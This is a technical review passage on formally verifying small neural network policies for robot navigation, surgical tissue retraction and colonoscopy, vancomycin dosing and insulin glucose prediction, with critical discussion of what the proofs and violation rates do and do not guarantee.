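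Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, timed these methods on navigation policies. The property was that the robot does not drive forward when three beams show an obstacle close ahead and the sides are clear. They used a PC with an Intel i5-13600KF processor and an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti graphics card. ProVe_SLR is an exact counter that uses tighter bounds and checks many pieces at once on the GPU. CountingProVe_SLR is a probabilistic method built on it, and its lower bounds hold with more than 99% confidence.

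| Policy | Basic exact count | ProVe_SLR (exact) | CountingProVe (lower bound) | CountingProVe_SLR (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 inputs, 32 ReLUs | over 24 h | 27.98%, 3 h 46 min | 26.47%, 2 h 17 min | 25.98%, 42 min |
| B: 9 inputs, 32 ReLUs | over 24 h | 20.88%, 4 h 20 min | 19.73%, 2 h 31 min | 19.95%, 48 min |
| C: 9 inputs, 32 ReLUs | over 24 h | 25.62%, 3 h 12 min | 24.64%, 2 h 2 min | 24.26%, 47 min |
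| D: 13 inputs, 128 ReLUs | over 24 h | 22.13%, 5 h 41 min | 20.99%, 3 h 21 min | 21.24%, 1 h 30 min |

A complete verifier would reject policies A, B and C. The exact counts show that B violates the property on the smallest share of the region. The lower bounds rank the policies in the same order, but they could not establish that order alone, because B's true violation rate might be far above its lower bound.

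For rates this high, though, plain random sampling would be enough. Ten thousand random inputs estimate a rate of 28% to within about one percentage point, which is enough to rank A, B and C almost immediately. The paper accepts that sampling is orders of magnitude faster but argues that it can miss very rare violations. In its example, a network with three inputs and 64 ReLUs, a million samples found no violation, while ProVe_SLR found a rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a million samples would contain 1.2 violations on average, and would contain none about 30% of the time. The million clean samples had also shown, with 99% confidence, that the rate was below 0.0005%. Sampling can't prove that the rate is zero, but an ordinary query to a complete verifier can, without any counting.

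Exact counting is more useful when the location of the violations matters as well as their share. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, a 2025 paper, uses a probabilistic list of unsafe regions to build a safety layer that works while the robot is moving. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares exact and approximate ways to map the unsafe region. On a small aircraft benchmark, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 to 13 seconds. The survey does not specify the hardware.

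### Whether violation rates predict collisions

A violation rate weights every input in the region equally, but a robot encounters some inputs far more often than others. The rate therefore equals the probability of an unsafe decision only if inputs are uniformly distributed over the region.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used simulation to test how the violation rate relates to collisions. They trained five PPO policies for the newer TurtleBot4, each with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The policies had violation rates of 0.8% to 2.8%, and the robot collided in 1 to 2% of ordinary runs. When it started near inputs that the verification tool had identified as violations, it collided in 17 to 23% of runs.

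To check whether those starting points were simply difficult, the researchers started the other four policies near the first policy's violations. Those four collided only 1 to 3% of the time. Each policy has its own weak spots, so a developer cannot verify one and assume that the others fail in the same places.

The evidence that a lower violation rate means a safer robot is mixed. Among the five PPO policies, the one with the lowest rate (0.8%) collided in 19% of runs near its violations, and the one with the highest rate (2.8%) collided in 21%. Among four policies trained with another algorithm, TD3, a higher violation rate always came with more collisions, from 12% of runs at a rate of 1.0% to 34% at a rate of 6.5%. Larger networks also tended to have higher violation rates, with averages rising from 1.7% for two layers of 32 units to 4.6% for six layers of 256. But each average covers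 only four policies, and the results for the three smaller sizes overlap. None of these counting studies is reported to have influenced a robot in use.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a related score in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. For each of many states, the tool POLAR computes a set containing every action the policy could take if the sensor readings were slightly off. The score is the share of states where the whole set stays within a safety margin. Because POLAR over-approximates the possible actions, it is incomplete and can mark a safe state as unsafe. They also tried the policies on a physical Clearpath Jackal, a larger wheeled robot.

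The method developed by He and colleagues performed best, with a score of 99.1% and collisions in 1.7% of runs. The other policies show that a high score does not rule out frequent collisions. One trained with no safety constraint scored 98.4% but collided in 15% of runs, while one trained to limit its average risk scored lower, at 97.4%, and collided in only 4%. He and colleagues conclude that verification reveals risks that are not visible in the average cost.

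### From single moves to whole journeys

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini divide the field into step-wise verification, which covers open-loop properties of single decisions, and multi-step verification, for closed-loop properties of whole journeys. Standard complete verifiers such as Marabou, the most mature tools available, can check step-wise properties.

The difference matters for the collision properties of Amir and colleagues, which apply only where the robot has room to turn. A policy could satisfy all three properties and still drive, one permitted step at a time, into a gap too narrow to turn in, where it has no safe move left.

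Ruling this out requires a model of what the sensors will show after each step, which mapless navigation lacks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes what existing methods assume instead. One early study verified a simulated quadrotor with laser sensors over whole flights, but it needed linear equations of motion, a ReLU network and surroundings divided into finitely many cells. Methods that follow sets of states through time need accurate, deterministic models and have worked mostly on small simulated systems. The survey adds that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so the tools are hard to compare.

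Statistical methods avoid the modelling problem by running a simulator many times. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate training with such tests and enlarge the set of starting states as the policy improves. If 459 random runs in a row are free of violations, for example, the probability of a violation is below 1%, with 99% confidence. The test covers whole runs of a fixed length, but it is not a proof, and it holds only for the conditions that the simulator samples. In the laboratory, the researchers ran a policy on a physical cart-pole or quadrotor only if it had passed this test or had a mathematical certificate. The neural policies were checked by the statistical test, so their verification was not exact.

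### Transformers, diffusion models and robot makers

The policies that Amir and colleagues verified have 32 ReLUs each. Many current robot policies are transformers or diffusion models, and more computing time alone is not enough to extend complete verification to them.

A transformer weighs the parts of its input against each other in a step called attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies exponentials. Splitting never makes every case linear, as with the voltage products in AC power flow, so branch and bound is no longer complete. Transformers also act on a varying-length history of observations, which makes the input region harder to define. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action by running a network several times. A query about a single decision would therefore need several linked copies of the network, much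 like the 12-step cycles that caused all of Marabou's timeouts.

Manganaris and colleagues report that many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear units. They cite early attempts to verify newer network designs by computing bounds that contain every possible output. Proofs obtained this way are valid, but the method can fail to prove some properties that are true. They expect progress to come from accepting somewhat weaker guarantees so that verification can scale.

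Policies with memory are a smaller extension, and the recent work on them is also probabilistic. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates violation rates for policies whose decisions depend on past observations. In simulated grid worlds, the estimated rates were about 1% on a 4 × 4 grid, 13% on an 8 × 8 grid and less than 1% on a 16 × 16 grid. Each estimate took milliseconds.

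No robot maker is known to have reported using a complete verifier on a navigation policy, and neither 2026 survey names one that has. Manganaris and colleagues mention the manufacturer 1X Technologies, but only as an example of a company developing household robots, which would need stronger guarantees.

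## Surgical robots: tissue retraction and colonoscopy

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments inside the patient. Researchers hope to automate the repetitive parts so that the surgeon can concentrate on the critical ones. Reinforcement learning can produce policies for such tasks, but even a rare mistake could injure the patient. A group at the University of Verona has applied verifiers to two surgical policies, one that lifts tissue out of the way and one that steers an endoscope through the colon. Both studies took place entirely in simulation.

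### Exposing a kidney tumour

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) simulated an operation to remove part of a kidney. A layer of fat hides the tumour, so one arm of a da Vinci surgical robot has to move there, grasp the fat and lift it to a given position. The policy has eight inputs: whether the gripper is open or closed, the three coordinates of the instrument's tip, the three coordinates of its current goal, and the distance from the tip to the goal. At each step it can move the tip by 0.5 mm in either direction along each axis, or leave it where it is.

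The reward increases as the tip gets closer to its goal. To train a safer policy, the researchers subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the tip left a cylindrical workspace or the arm touched an organ. Rewards otherwise lie between −1 and 0, so the penalty is as large as that whole range.

The eleven safety properties are limits on the tip's position, five for the approach and six for the lift. Each has the form

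if x₁ ∈ [a₁, b₁], …, x₈ ∈ [a₈, b₈], then y(unsafe) < y(alternative),

where y is the network's score for a movement, and the unsafe movement takes the tip past the limit. The paper names the direction of each limit but gives no numbers for the input ranges.

### A verifier that splits the inputs

The verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound each score. If the upper bound for the unsafe movement is below the lower bound for the alternative, the property holds throughout the region. If the intervals overlap, the verifier halves the region along one input and repeats the check on each half.

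Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the unsafe movement scores x, and the alternative scores x + 0.2. The alternative always scores higher, but the intervals [0, 1] and [0.2, 1.2] overlap. After three rounds of halving, each piece is 0.125 wide. On the first piece, the unsafe score is at most 0.125 and the alternative score is at least 0.2. The other seven pieces have the same gap, which proves the property. Bounding the difference between the scores, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did for their security classifiers, would have proved it without splitting.

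If the two scores cross inside the region, halving may never settle the piece that contains the crossing, as with the exact counts for wheeled robots. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) call this method ProVe in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To avoid splitting forever, they stop at a set precision ε, so ProVe is complete only down to that precision. Pore and colleagues describe the same procedure without stating a precision.

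Neither surgical study reports solving times. On aircraft networks with five inputs, ProVe took between 5 and 345 seconds per property on a desktop computer with an Nvidia 2070 graphics card, an 8-core processor and 16 GB of memory. More inputs can make it far slower. For example, dividing each of the retraction policy's seven continuous inputs into ten slices would produce ten million pieces.

### Violation rates with and without the penalty

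Pore and colleagues report a violation rate for each limit.

| Limit | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (towards the spine) | 91.4% | 24.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 7.6% | 0% |
| Approach, lower z | 61.5% | 9.4% |
| Approach, upper z | 29.8% | 0% |
| Lift, lower x | 11.3% | 0% |
| Lift, upper x | 20.7% | 0% |
| Lift, lower y | 75.0% | 0% |
| Four other limits | 0% | 0% |
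| Mean of all eleven | 27.0% | 3.1% |

The penalty did not make the policy worse at its task. On average, the camera could see 41% of the tumour's surface with the penalty and 42% without it.

The mean of 3.1% counts every limit equally, so it can hide frequent violations of an important one. Almost three quarters of it comes from the limit that protects the spine, which the safer policy still breaks in nearly a quarter of the region. The paper suggests giving more weight to the properties whose violation would do the most damage.

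They also trained policies with penalties for only some of the limits. One of these, trained to respect the limits on x during the approach, never broke them but broke the upper z limit in 100% of the region. A snapshot taken about halfway through training with all the penalties had a mean rate of 39.3%, worse than the policy trained with none. As with the wheeled robots, little can be inferred about one policy from the result for another. This variation between policies also weakens the main comparison, since the paper gives only one set of rates for each kind of training and part of the gap could be due to chance.

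Pore and colleagues used the verifier to measure policies after training and did not use the results to select or retrain any of them. The verifier's influence is recorded as "none reported".

### Steering an endoscope by brightness

In the second study, verification did help to select a policy. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues simulated a camera capsule, 36 mm long and 14 mm wide, that travels through models of the colon made from CT scans. Earlier systems steered towards the darkest part of the image, which is usually the deepest, but at a sharp bend this can drive the capsule into the inner wall.

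The policy has only 16 inputs. The researchers divided each camera image into a 4 × 4 grid and used the average brightness of each square, scaled from 0 to 1. They kept the input this small partly to make verification easier, whereas an earlier controller from the same group used images of 128 × 128 pixels. The five outputs are up, down, left, right and centre, where "centre" means no turn. The capsule keeps moving forward at 3 mm per second whatever the output.

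A nearby wall reflects the camera's light and looks bright, so the researchers used brightness as a sign of danger. The first property is:

- input: all four squares in the top row are between 0.8 and 1, and the other twelve are between 0 and 0.6;
- output: the policy does not choose "up".

The other three properties are the same for the bottom row, the left column and the right column.

The researchers compared ordinary PPO with a constrained version, Lagrangian PPO. It adds a cost of 1 for every time step in which the capsule touches the wall, and aims to keep the expected total for a run below 500. To do so, training maximises

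reward − λ · (cost − 500)

and adjusts the weight λ, which rises while the cost is too high. This limits contact on average but does not rule out a dangerous choice for any particular image, which is why the researchers added verification.

The researchers trained 5,000 policies on the hardest colon model, kept the best 300 for each method and checked them with VeriNet, which is complete for ReLU networks. VeriNet bounds the network's outputs and splits on undecided ReLUs. The paper doesn't describe the hidden layers, so we can't tell how large the networks were. The computer had an Intel i7-9700K processor and an Nvidia RTX 2070 graphics card.

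| Policies with a counterexample, out of 300 | PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| No counterexample to any property | 0 | 3 |

The constraint reduced violations of every property, though hardly at all for "right". If a constrained policy's results on the four checks were independent, about ten policies would have passed all four. Only three did, which suggests that policies that avoid one wrong turn tend to make another. A similar trade-off may explain why the retraction policies trained on only some limits did so badly on others.

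The constrained policy in the paper's navigation results is one of the three that passed verification. It reached the end of all four colon models and took a shorter path than the PPO policy in three of them. Verification therefore influenced which network was run, but only in a simulator. The paper doesn't report whether the three policies touched the wall less often than the constrained policies that failed, so it is unclear whether choosing a policy by proof made navigation safer.

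### What "entirely safe" leaves out

Corsi and colleagues call the three policies "entirely safe", but this holds only for the four properties. A policy that always chose "centre" would satisfy all four and still drive into the wall at the first bend.

The input regions also leave out some of the most dangerous images. When the capsule is very close to the upper wall, the second row of squares may also be brighter than 0.6. The first property then no longer applies, and the policy may choose "up". The same happens in a corner, where the top row and the left column are both bright.

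The properties also do not cover force, although excessive force is what perforates a colon. *Surgical Subtask Automation for Intraluminal Procedures using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pore, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, uses a more direct measure of perforation in an earlier experiment in the simulator. It counts a perforation when the endoscope pushes the wall out by 3 cm, a threshold based on how far rectal tissue can stretch. Proving that this never happens would be a closed-loop problem and would need a model of how the colon deforms.

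The proofs also assume that the robot always takes the action with the highest score. PPO policies choose partly at random during training, and Pore and colleagues mention some randomness in how their agent selects actions. If the robot used the usual softmax formula to choose between two actions with scores of 1.0 and 1.1, it would take the lower-scoring one 48% of the time.

### Does a low violation rate mean little harm?

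Both the retraction paper and the ProVe paper describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. As with the wheeled robots, that holds only if the inputs are spread evenly over the region; otherwise, the bound needs an extra factor.

Let VR be the violation rate and P the share of the robot's decisions in the region that break the property. If the robot visits no part of the region more than K times as often as it would under an even spread, then

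P ≤ K · VR.

If the robot's actual inputs fill only 1% of the region, K is at least 100, and with a violation rate of 3%, P could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The retraction policy is an extreme case because the six coordinates already determine its eighth input, the distance between the tip and the goal. Each property still gives the distance its own range, so the region can include inputs where the coordinates put the tip 1 cm from the goal but the distance input is 10 cm. The consistent inputs form a surface with no volume inside the region. If the distance can vary independently of the coordinates, the violation rate therefore measures only inputs that the robot can never receive, and it could be 3% whether the policy is safe or unsafe on the inputs the robot does receive.

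Pore and colleagues compared the violations with the states that the policy visited in 1,000 simulated runs. The violations lay mostly where the tip's y coordinate was low and the goal was far away, and the policy rarely went there. This is better evidence of safety than the violation rate, but the comparison shows only two of the eight inputs and does not count how often the policy broke a limit. Even a small share of bad decisions would matter, because moving the tip 5 cm takes 100 steps. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a limit, about one operation in ten would include a violation.

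Violating inputs that a robot never meets in testing can still cause harm if something later moves it towards them. In a 2024 study of adversarial inputs, Corsi and colleagues tested 25 policies in a simple grid world for about 120,000 moves each, without a collision. The violation rates were under 0.1%, but when the agent started near a violating input, it collided in roughly 1 to 2% of runs. During an operation, a patient's breathing or a slipping piece of tissue could similarly move a robot towards a violating input.

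A counterexample may be a pattern of bright and dark squares that no real colon would produce, so some of the 597 rejected policies may never make the mistake in practice. A proof rules out violations for every input in the region, including all those the robot can reach. The proofs for the three colonoscopy policies are therefore stronger evidence than the rejections.

### Robot arms and simple overrides

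Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli also tried ProVe on a simulated Panda, a commercial robot arm. The network takes the angles of six joints and the three coordinates of a target, and it has two outputs per joint, one for each direction of rotation. Each joint has two properties, one for each of its limits, which require that the policy does not turn the joint further when it is at that limit, whatever the other inputs are.

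The researchers propose that, before each step of the arm, a controller check whether the current input lies in one of the listed violating regions. With the violation rates they found, searching the list took less than 0.01 seconds, about as long as the arm needs for a 2° step. At a rate of about 12%, the search would take 1.02 seconds, too long for smooth movement. They do not report any effect on a robot in use.

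An engineer could enforce limits this simple without a verifier, because a few lines of code could block any command to turn a joint past its limit or to turn the endoscope towards a bright edge of the image. Such an override would work with any network, including one too large to verify. But it must also supply another action, and a robot whose commands it keeps blocking may get stuck. A policy verified to satisfy a limit needs no override for it, so exact verification is most useful when no safe replacement action is obvious.

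### From simulation to real tissue

Pore's thesis shows that retraction policies can transfer to hardware. It tested earlier policies, which were trained without the workspace penalty and not formally verified. They ran on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot, with a phantom (a physical model of the anatomy). A policy trained with PPO exposed 38% of the tumour on average, and one that also learned from human demonstrations exposed 90%. Pore and colleagues planned phantom tests of the verified policies in 2021, and the colonoscopy study planned experiments on a real robot with changing light, fluids and a moving colon. No results from either plan are known.

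Later work on the same tasks has used other methods. *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the colonoscopy study but relies on human intervention for safety. In *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2025), Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues studied tissue retraction on the da Vinci Research Kit, using transformers that learn from human demonstrations and take measured forces as input. Force is more directly related to patient injury than workspace limits are, but transformers are much harder to verify than the small networks in the Verona studies. The tool comparison in the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues includes aircraft tasks and standard control problems, but no surgical tasks.

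## Drug dosing: vancomycin and insulin

A drug-dosing controller has few inputs, and pharmacology provides an equation for how each dose affects the body. Researchers can therefore try to prove properties of a whole course of treatment, which the surgical studies could not do because they had no model of the tissue. Exact verification has been applied to the dosing of two drugs, insulin and the antibiotic vancomycin, which treats severe infections.

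Vancomycin has a narrow safe range. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little leaves the infection untreated. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses a dose every 12 hours. Its five inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one more ReLU at the output keeps the dose from going negative. The verified property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

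### From a safe course of treatment to a safe dose

The study uses a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V_d. The drug enters the blood at a rate set by k_a and leaves it at a rate set by k_e. At time t after a dose D, the concentration from that dose is

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V_d·(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

It rises from zero to a peak and then falls, and the contributions of successive doses add up. The safety condition follows in four steps.

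1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak, t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e), which is the same for every dose size.
2. At that time, everything in the formula except D is a constant for a given patient. The peak is therefore κ·D for some fixed number κ.
3. If doses are at least t* apart, every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one comes. The concentration c already in the blood can then only fall.
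4. After a new dose d, the total therefore never exceeds c + κ·d.

The network is safe if, for every c from 0 to C_safe, it chooses a dose d with

c + κ·d ≤ C_safe.

This condition is linear in the network's input and output, so an ordinary verifier can check it. If it holds, the concentration stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same condition applies again. Teuber and colleagues used an argument with the same structure for cruise control.

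The values in a file that accompanies the case make a worked example, although they have no units: k_a = 4.5, k_e = 3.5, V_d = 10, C_safe = 30 and an interval of 2 between doses. The peak comes at t* = 0.25, when the two exponentials are about 0.4149 and 0.3227. This gives

κ = 4.5/10 × (0.4149 − 0.3227) ≈ 0.0415.

If the drug's concentration in the blood is already 20, it can rise by 10 before reaching the limit of 30, so the largest permitted dose is 10/0.0415, or about 241. A dose of 200 keeps the total below 28.3. A dose of 250 would give a bound of 30.4, and the verifier would return that input as a counterexample. The bound overestimates the peak concentration because the old drug continues to leave the blood while the new dose is rising to its peak.

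These values hardly test the part of the proof about repeated doses. After an interval of 2, less than 1% of a dose's peak remains, so the concentration before each later dose would be below 0.3. If the interval stands for 12 hours, the drug's half-life in the model is about 1.2 hours, whereas vancomycin's is usually four to six hours in people with healthy kidneys and much longer in people with failing kidneys.

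### Joining a verifier to a proof assistant

Marabou, the complete verifier in this study, cannot handle exponentials or an unlimited series of doses. A proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof written by a person, can handle both but works poorly on large trained networks. Sirman and colleagues divided the work between Marabou and a proof assistant called Rocq, and connected them through Vehicle, a language for stating properties of neural networks. The user writes the property once, in ordinary clinical quantities, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou and statements that Rocq can use.

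*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers in the cruise control study connected the theorem prover's result to the verifier's result by an argument on paper, and no program checked that both results concerned the same property. The Vehicle tool generates the property for both the prover and the verifier from one file. It also stores a fingerprint of the network so that a later check can detect whether someone has replaced it.

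Besides Rocq, Vehicle works with the proof assistants Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In all four, Daggitt and colleagues proved that a simple model of a car with a neural controller never leaves the road in a crosswind, as long as the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The drug model also needs derivatives and exponentials, and Rocq has an extensive library for these. The proof takes about 1,200 lines.

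The exponentials in κ are usually irrational, and Vehicle cannot express irrational numbers, so the user supplies rounded bounds slightly above and below each one. Marabou's query uses whichever bounds make κ larger, and Rocq proves that each pair of bounds encloses the exact value. In the example, rounding lowers the largest permitted dose from 240.99 to 240.76.

Which way to round depends on which rate constant is larger. If k_a is larger, the fraction at the front of the formula and the difference of exponentials are both positive. If k_e is larger, both are negative. The explanation in *Vancomycert* has these signs the wrong way round. An engineer who followed it in the worked example would permit a dose of 241.3 and let the bound reach 30.01. The specification's code has the signs right, so the mistake does not affect the proof. It was also avoidable, since at the peak the formula simplifies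 to

κ = e^(−k_e·t*) / V_d,

which is always positive and contains only one exponential to round up.

A second technical problem was that Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so the researchers verified a slightly stronger condition, with "less than" in place of "at most". No positive dose can satisfy that condition when the concentration is already at the limit. For the top 1% of the range, they instead required a dose below a tiny threshold (0.001 in the example), which they counted as zero. A real device would have to round such doses down to zero, because the network's output is always slightly positive.

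The file that Vehicle exports states Marabou's verdict as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. An error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore make the final theorem false for this network, even though every step Rocq checked would be correct. A verified checker for Marabou's proof certificates exists in Imandra. Vehicle does not yet use it, but Daggitt and colleagues expect to add it later.

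### Two accounts of one case

Daggitt and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, and Sirman and colleagues published theirs in June. The papers share several researchers but differ on points that matter for judging the result.

The most important difference is in how the network was trained. According to the May paper, the researchers used Vehicle to build the safety property into the training. The June paper describes ordinary training on example doses and says it does not cover training with the property. We therefore can't tell whether a network trained only on examples would have passed verification. The specification in the June paper also rescales the network's inputs, while the file exported in May passes them on unchanged, so the two papers may not be about the same trained network.

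The May paper calls the first step of the proof trivial because the concentration is zero. But by the paper's own definitions, even the shortest sequence contains one dose. The June paper correctly proves this step using the verified condition.

The May paper also prints a command that sets k_a to 3.5 and k_e to 4.5, while the exported file sets k_a to 4.5 and k_e to 3.5. With the printed values, Marabou would accept a dose of up to about 310 at a concentration of 20. For the patient described in the exported file, the bound would then be almost 33 instead of 30. The exported file records the values it relies on, so this is probably a misprint, but it shows how easily two halves of a proof can end up with different values when people copy numbers by hand.

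### From the model to a patient

The theorem's total excludes any drug that was in the blood before the first dose. The network receives the starting concentration when it chooses that dose, but afterwards the total includes only the doses it has given. Suppose k_a is 1 per hour, k_e is 0.1 per hour, and a patient starts at the limit of 30. The network gives almost nothing at first. Twelve hours later the true concentration is 9, but the theorem's total is nearly zero, which permits a dose that would peak at 30 on its own. When that dose peaks, about 7 of the old drug remains, so the true concentration is about 37.

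A blood test would detect the old drug, so a network that received real measurements would output a smaller dose. The theorem is also easy to repair by adding a term c·e^(−k_e·t) for the drug present at the start. This term only decreases over time, so the rest of the proof still works.

A more serious problem is that the model describes a swallowed dose that the gut absorbs gradually. Vancomycin passes poorly from the gut into the blood, so hospitals give it by mouth mainly for gut infections and by drip into a vein for infections elsewhere. Injecting the worked example's dose of 241 all at once would raise the concentration immediately by 241/10, or about 24, instead of gradually by 10. The total would reach 44, well above the limit of 30.

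The method would still work for a drip. An amount D that enters the blood directly can raise the concentration by at most D/V_d, however slowly it runs in. The condition would become

c + d/V_d ≤ C_safe,

which is simpler than the original because it contains no exponentials. But it permits smaller doses, so researchers would have to verify the network again and perhaps retrain it.

The input region is also narrow. Marabou checked temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Many healthy people have a count below 7,500, so successful treatment could bring a patient's count below the range, and a severe infection could push it above.

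Each run of Marabou also covers only one set of values for k_a, k_e and V_d, although the Rocq proof works for any positive values with k_a ≠ k_e. Doctors can only estimate these values. If the patient's true V_d were 8 instead of 10, every dose would raise the concentration by 25% more than in the proof.

The network is only a demonstration. It learned from synthetic data on 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a rule that the researchers had written. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well it treats infections, and a network that gave only negligible doses would satisfy the safety property. Neither paper reports solving times or hardware for the check, and no influence has been reported.

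A device could also enforce this property without a verifier. A line of code could compute the largest safe dose at any moment, (C_safe − c)/κ, and reduce any larger dose the network proposes to that amount. The Rocq proof would then hold for every network. Unlike the overrides for surgical robots, this one always has a safe replacement, which is a smaller dose. The study's lasting contribution is therefore its method of joining the two kinds of proof, which could also work for properties that no simple cap can enforce.

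### Choosing insulin doses with a predicted glucose level

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas doses it for them with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that connects the two. An overdose can cause a coma or death, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Many of these algorithms choose the dose by predicting future glucose, so a faulty prediction can lead to a dangerous dose.

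In 2018, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, trained small ReLU networks to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead from the previous three hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. For each patient, one network predicts the average outcome and others predict a low and a high estimate. The controller encodes these networks as a MILP, in the same way as a verifier does, but uses it to choose doses instead of proving a property. The solver looks for a dosing schedule that

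- brings the average prediction as close as possible to 140 mg/dL,
- keeps the low estimate above 70 mg/dL, the threshold for dangerously low glucose,
- keeps the high estimate below 210 mg/dL.

The pump delivers the first dose of the schedule, and the controller solves the problem again when the next reading arrives five minutes later.

Dutta and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. When an established physiological model simulated the patient, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 93% of the time. When networks trained on real patients' records simulated the patient, the figure was 69%. In the second test, the controller's network and the simulated patient were trained on the same data, a weakness the researchers partly acknowledge. If both had learned the same false effect of insulin, the simulated patient would have responded as the controller's network predicted.

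### More insulin must not raise the prediction

Two of the same researchers later looked for this kind of error in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020). The paper checks monotonicity, which requires that more insulin never raise the predicted glucose if everything else stays the same.

A network can easily learn, wrongly, that insulin raises glucose. People usually take a large dose just before a meal, and the meal raises their glucose before the insulin takes full effect. Meal records are unreliable, so the network doesn't receive them as input and may attribute the rise to the insulin. A controller that relied on such a network could respond to dangerously low glucose by giving more insulin.

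The networks predict glucose 60 minutes ahead from seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the previous half hour. Kushner and colleagues trained three designs on data from a clinical trial. The plain design has two layers of eight ReLUs. The split design processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, as the 2018 controller did. The constrained design is a split network with restrictions on the signs of its weights.

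To check a network, they placed two copies side by side in one MILP. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that one insulin dose is up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. The solver then maximises

second prediction − first prediction.

If the maximum is zero or less, the property holds for that insulin input. Checking small increases is enough, because ten increases of 0.1 units add up to one unit. The method is complete if the solver runs until it has proved the maximum.

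The input region allows glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL, with changes of at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The dose under test can be up to 5 units, and the other six doses can be up to 0.1 units each. The last row of the table is a simple forecast that glucose will not change.

| Model | Typical error (root mean square) | Predictions within 20% | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46 mg/dL | 63% | counterexample |
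| Split network | 47 mg/dL | 62% | counterexample |
| Constrained network | 46 mg/dL | 61% | proved |
| No change in glucose | 56 mg/dL | 58% | holds trivially |

Test accuracy did not reveal the difference between the networks. In the worst case, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the split network's prediction by about 25 mg/dL, a rate of 250 mg/dL per unit.

The first counterexamples were not very realistic because their glucose readings zigzagged by the maximum permitted amount. Kushner and colleagues therefore repeated the check with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial, varying only the insulin. The violations were almost as large. In one history, the patient's glucose had fallen to 43 mg/dL. The split network predicted 181 mg/dL an hour later, and 208 mg/dL if the patient had received 0.1 units more insulin 15 minutes earlier. Most of the robot studies did not include such a check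 against recorded inputs.

The violations were larger at normal or low glucose, where extra insulin does the most harm, than at high glucose. Only 6% of the training readings were in the low range.

Kushner and colleagues report no solving times, only the average time to train a network, which was 10 minutes 42 seconds on a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. But 10,800 histories and seven insulin inputs make at least 75,600 problems for each network. At a minute each, these would have taken more than seven weeks, so a typical problem probably took much less than a minute. The plain network has only 16 ReLUs, or 32 in two copies.

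### Monotonicity by design

In the constrained network, the weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer cannot be positive, and the later weights on the path to the output cannot be negative. During training, any weight that breaks this rule is set to zero. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so more insulin can only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged. For example,

100 + 3·ReLU(20 − 4i)

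falls from 160 to 148 as the insulin dose i rises from 0 to 1, and no increase in i can make it rise. This argument holds for every input and for networks of any size, so the MILP's proof for the constrained network only confirmed what its design had already guaranteed.

The verifier was more useful for the other two networks, where it found a dangerous error that test accuracy had not revealed. Its recorded effect was a redesign within a research study. The researchers concluded that it is hard to make a network monotonic over a wide range of inputs without a suitable structure and constraints on the weights.

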